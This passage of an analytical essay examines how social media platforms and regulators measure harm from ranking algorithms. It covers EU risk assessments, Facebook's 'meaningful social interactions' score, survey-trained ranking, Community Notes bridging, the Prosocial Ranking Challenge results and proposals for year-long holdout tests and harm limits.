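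The large platforms published their first risk assessments in late 2024. These typically rate a risk before any safeguards, describe the company's safeguards, and then rate the remaining risk. For example, a company might score compulsive use by minors at 4 out of 5 for both likelihood and severity, and multiply the two to get 16. If it then lists its break reminder, parental controls and time limits and lowers the likelihood to 2, the score falls to 8, but nobody has shown that half as many minors use the app compulsively. Unless the company reports how many people use the reminder and what happens to them afterwards, a reminder that two teenagers in 1,000 take up could lower the score as much as one that works for half of them.

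Civil-society groups that reviewed the first round complained that the companies gave too little data to judge whether their safeguards worked, and focused more on harmful posts than on the design of the service. Companies have reasons to do both, because they already count the posts they remove, while an estimate of how much depression their ranking causes would be expensive and uncertain. Plaintiffs could also use such an estimate in court, as they did with internal research from Project Mercury.

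The Commission has begun to challenge assessments of this kind. In 2024 it opened an investigation into whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded indicators of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings, which it can contest before the Commission makes a decision.

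The indicators the Commission named are engagement metrics that TikTok already records. Frequent opening and late-night use are reasonable warning signs, but a nurse on night shifts and a teenager who can't stop scrolling may produce the same log. If regulators start to judge companies by night-time minutes, the companies will have a reason to reduce them. They could do that by helping teenagers sleep or by shifting the same use to earlier in the evening. The maximum fine for breaking the Act is also set without measuring harm, at 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

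## Can better measures narrow the gap?

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the goal of Facebook's News Feed team would change from helping users find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports another motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave.

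Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers depending on whether the people were friends, strangers or members of the same group. To help set the weights, it asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful, according to KEYT, a California television station. They cared more about who was interacting than about the type of interaction.

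A furious comment could earn as many points as a kind one. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn that divisive posts were spreading best. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant and no share had text, the post earned 545,000 points before multipliers, as many as it would have earned from 545,000 likes.

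BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had reason to complain, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the party's share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares gave angry voices more reach, and that misinformation and toxic or violent posts were unusually common among reshares.

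Facebook's experiments looked less alarming. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 test in which MSI ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. But such a comparison misses most spillovers, such as angrier posts from publishers that reach both groups.

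In spring 2020 Facebook stopped ranking civic and health posts higher for the comments and shares they were likely to attract further down a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. Staff proposed extending the change. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not launch it if it materially reduced the company's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) score, which its own researchers had linked to harm.

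Facebook's spokesman replied to the report, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." That denied a broader claim than the researchers had made. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said more directly that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

### Predicting the answer to a survey

Facebook's survey asked about kinds of interaction in general. In survey-trained ranking, a company instead asks a random sample of users about particular posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. It trains a model to predict the answers from the post, the user and past engagement, and adds the predicted answer to the ranking score for all users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that led to Cunningham and colleagues' paper already used such surveys.

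One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Even a correlation this weak can be useful, because a feed has many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the 1% of posts with the highest predictions will get answers about 0.53 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.67 for a perfect model. In a 15-day test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to Facebook's ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

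Users' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had found that asking users whether a post angers them often gets different answers from asking whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, most people choose four or five, so YouTube has offered mostly flattering options, up to "absolutely outstanding".

Most of these questions concern value to the person answering. Companies can also ask users about effects on other people, as Facebook did with "Is this post good for the world?", but the answers are opinions about harm, not observations of it. Companies can also pick a question because its answers suit them. Former employees have said that Facebook chose "good for the world" because it correlated with existing measures of misinformation. That makes the answers useful for ranking but less convincing as independent confirmation that those measures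 are right.

### Value as a hidden variable

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to infer value without a survey. They let $V$ be 1 if a user values an item and 0 if not, and estimated

$$P(V = 1 \mid A, B)$$

where $B$ is a list of ordinary behaviours, such as opening an item or replying to it, and $A$ is an "anchor", a behaviour whose relationship to value the designers assume in advance. They applied the method to notifications that Twitter's software had recommended to millions of users. Their anchor was a click on "See less often", and they assumed that nobody clicks this on something they value, so $P(V=1 \mid A=1) = 0$.

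The method makes three assumptions about the anchor.

- It carries information about value, whatever else the user did.
- It doesn't influence any other behaviour in the model.
- Once a user has clicked it, the behaviours that led up to the click, such as opening the notification, add no information about value.

The researchers also needed to know how often people open notifications they value and ones they don't. To estimate this, they compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by the recommender, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose people open 10% of the random notifications and 20% of the chosen ones. Then they open 10% of the notifications they don't value and 30% of those they do, since the chosen ones are an even mix of both and the average of 10% and 30% is 20%.

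Suppose users open 200,000 of a million chosen notifications, and value 150,000 of the ones they open but not the other 50,000. If they click "See less often" on 1,000 of the opened notifications, all those clicks come from the 50,000, a rate of 2%, so each click represents 50 opened notifications that users didn't value. Suppose users also reply to 10,000 of the opened notifications and click "See less often" on 20 of those 10,000. Then about 1,000 of the replies ($20 \times 50$) were to notifications they didn't value, and the estimated probability of value given a reply is 0.9.

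The 2% is the weak point because the calculation assumes that somebody who replies to a worthless notification is as likely to click "See less often" as somebody who opens one and does nothing. A user drawn into a quarrel may reply five times and never click the button, and the model will count the quarrel as valuable. In the Twitter data, the estimated probability of value was 0.932 after a reply and 0.652 after a click on the notification.

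The estimates also depend on which behaviours the designers connect. In one version, they left out how opening or clicking a notification influences whether people use "See less often". Watching a video then lowered the probability of value from the starting 0.5 to 0.254. When they added that influence, the same data gave 0.772. They preferred this version partly because it matched their expectation that watching a video is a good sign. The expectation is reasonable, but it means the designers' beliefs about value helped select the measure of value. Milli, Belli and Hardt suggest checking the estimates against survey answers, but don't report such a check.

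The method has an advantage over fixed weights like Facebook's because it can learn that the same behaviour means different things in different situations. Long activity in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (0.906) and much weaker evidence if the user was already in the app (0.641).

### Ratings, buttons and retention

Surveys are one kind of non-engagement signal, meaning information used to rank posts that doesn't come from engagement. Companies also use quality ratings, which give a post the same score for every viewer, and user controls such as blocking an account or asking to see less of a topic.

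Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that engagement ranking keeps more people on a platform than a chronological feed does. Workshop participants generally believed that adding quality ratings raises long-term retention further. The public evidence includes Facebook's two-year clickbait test and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. In both cases, the results looked worse for the company at first than they did later. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey prediction models correlated with retention, but the paper cites no clear public evidence for this.

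If quality raises retention, companies have a commercial reason to use it. But retention is still a measure of use. People may stay because a service is good for them, out of habit or because their friends are there. A test that finds higher retention shows that the change is commercially viable, but not that users are better off.

User controls give clearer evidence of what people want, but few people use them. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Data from rarely used controls can still help train a model. When Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict dislike, answers to the "worth your time" survey improved by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

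People also abuse controls, for example by reporting posts they don't want others to see. Platforms respond by capping the influence of these signals or giving each user a trust score. Pinterest combines in-app surveys with quality ratings and has published a guide to encourage other companies to do the same, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*.

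### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging methods promote material that people on different sides of a divide both approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes, in which users of X write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. The software predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$ with a technique called matrix factorisation:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

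Here $\mu$ is a constant, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. The software finds the positions that best explain who agrees with whom, without anyone labeling the raters as left or right. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to display the note.

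Suppose 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful, $\mu + i_u$ is 0.4 for everyone, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. A partisan note gets 1 from all 900 raters in one camp and 0 from all 100 in the other. A different note averages 0.9 in each camp. Both notes average 0.9 overall, but the best fit for the partisan note is $i_n = 0.1$ and $f_n = 0.5$, while for the other it is $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0$. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the system, required an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 for a note to count as helpful, so only the second would qualify.

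This keeps a large camp from winning by outvoting a small one, but a coordinated group could still pretend to disagree on most notes and then agree on one. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of such manipulation, mentions that X looks for cliques that rate notes together.

A single scale also misses other divisions. If both camps dislike a small religious minority, an unfair note about it could get broad approval. X keeps to one scale to avoid fitting random patterns, but expects to add more as its data grow, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Approval from both camps also doesn't show that a note reduces hostility between them, which researchers have to test separately.

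### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest published test of such alternatives began as a contest. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, offered \$60,000 in prizes for new ranking methods and estimated that recruiting and paying enough people to test one would cost about \$50,000. It received 21 entries and chose eight finalists. The organisers tested three entries and two methods of their own, which Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded.

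*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental results for 9,386 people. Like the hostile-post experiment on X, the study used a browser extension to change feeds without the platforms' help, but it covered Facebook, Reddit and X and ran for six months around the 2024 American election.

| Method | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization |
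|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not statistically significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, identity attacks and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not statistically significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | Not statistically significant |
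| Add News | Inserts news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 SD |

Across all five methods, polarization fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of the narrowing came from people rating their own party less warmly. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence.

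The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance and found significant changes in three. If none of the methods had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The polarization result (p < 0.05) would therefore be more convincing if it were replicated, although all five estimates pointed the same way. The evidence for bridging is weaker than the average suggests, because neither Diverse Approval nor Uprank Bridging had a clear effect on its own.

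The organisers announced the results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. This is accurate for X, where people spent about 19 seconds more a day, but they spent 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit. These decreases are small, and the increase on X suggests that its existing ranking was not maximizing the time people spent there. Users also reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 SD), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News made people less polarized but also less pleased with their feeds.

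Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted these methods, because the extension didn't work on phones and creators had no reason to tailor their posts to it. Creators would certainly respond, but in 2018 they responded to Facebook's well-intentioned score with more outrage. If a platform used a language model to reward compassion, creators might write compassionate posts, or they might just add a compassionate first sentence to angry ones.

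### Testing a whole year of changes

Moehring and colleagues wrote their 2025 proposals for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre. They want platforms to serve long-term user value, meaning what people want when they think ahead. Platforms could learn this from explicit settings, surveys or deliberate actions, but not from ambiguous behaviour alone.

Every platform would offer at least one feed designed for long-term value, and minors would get it by default. If a company didn't know what was valuable to minors, it would have to give them a non-personalised feed. Companies would also publish the data they use to rank content, the rough weight given to each input, and the metrics by which they judge their product teams, so anyone could see if a team's bonus depended only on engagement.

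Harm can take longer to appear than an ordinary test lasts, so platforms would also freeze the product for a random group of users for at least 12 months, starting a new group each year. They would compare this group with everyone else on retention, survey answers and measures such as well-being or conflict, and publish the results. An outside auditor would check that the company maintained the frozen version, for example by retraining its models, because neglecting it would make the new version look better than it is.

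This design would catch twenty small harmful changes that separate tests could not detect, but it measures only what a year of changes has added. If a feed was as harmful in January as in December, the comparison would show no difference.

Some laws already contained parts of the plan. Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024, requires platforms to disclose how they weigh content quality and users' stated preferences against engagement. Platforms must also disclose experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. In practice, those feeds are chronological or non-personalised. Moehring and colleagues consider them a poor alternative because chronological feeds reward frequent posting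 and few people choose them.

They also propose, only for countries outside the United States, that platforms measure and publish total harm to at-risk groups. American courts have blocked, on free-speech grounds, several laws that require platforms to make similar assessments or disclosures.

| Approach | What it measures | Who supplies the answers | How people could game it | Cost to the platform |
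|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey-trained ranking | Usually value to the user | People willing to answer | Creators imitate posts that score well | Space for surveys, perhaps some engagement |
| Hidden-variable model | Value to the user | All users, but the few who click the anchor count most | Groups click the anchor on rivals' posts | Little extra data, perhaps some engagement |
| Quality ratings and controls | Quality as raters define it, and what users reject | Paid raters and a few per cent of users | False reports and coordinated blocking | Raters' pay and some short-term engagement |
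| Bridging | Agreement across a known divide | Active raters, or a model that imitates them | Groups pose as opponents | Small gains or losses in time spent |
| Year-long tests | Whatever the surveys ask, including harm | People in both groups who reply | The company neglects the frozen version | Maintaining an old product, and publicity if results are bad |

### Harm as a limit

A company could put a measure of harm into the ranking score, or keep it outside as a limit that no product change may exceed. In the invented feed with a share $x$ of provocative posts, maximising watch time led to $x = 1$ and a net value of 50. If the company must also keep harm ($50x^2$) at or below 8, it stops at $x = 0.4$, where net value reaches its maximum of 68. Even a poor measure helps here. If surveys pick up only half of the harm, the company stops at about $x = 0.57$, where net value is still 66.6. Choosing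 the limit is harder for a real feed, because nobody knows where the best point is.

In 2020, Facebook's managers limited how much engagement could be lost to safety changes, refusing any that would materially reduce meaningful social interactions (MSI), the company's engagement metric. Under a limit on harm, they would instead refuse changes that raised engagement but did too much damage.

Setting a limit on measured harm reduces the problem Goodhart's law describes but doesn't eliminate it. A company well below the limit gains nothing by pushing the measure lower, so it has little reason to distort it. Once the company reaches the limit, it can increase engagement further only if measured harm doesn't rise, and changing the timing of the survey may be easier than changing the feed.

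Even if everyone is honest, a feature that exceeds a limit on harm can pass the test by chance. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a feature, all of them too harmful, and each has a 5% chance of passing because of random error. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the company retests each passing version on new users, the chance that at least one passes both tests is about 5%.

Narrower measures respond better to product changes than broad ones do. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 SD within six months, so a limit on depression would rarely block a change. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that raising general well-being was much harder. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% and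 general well-being didn't change.

But narrow measures can miss real changes. In 2020 Instagram found that recent changes had made bullying less severe but no less common, so the company would have received no credit under a limit on how often bullying occurs. A limit on an average can also miss the people most at risk. YouTube researchers have described a way to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who see the most of it, which protects someone with an eating disorder better than a small reduction for everyone.

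An audit can be harder to game than a limit the company checks itself, because outsiders can choose the questions and the timing. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey the public about bad experiences online, without needing any platform's data. Unlike the compliance auditor in Meta's settlement with the states, an auditor of harm would need a comparison group. It would also help to change some of the questions each year, because companies would try to learn them in advance if large fines depended on the answers.
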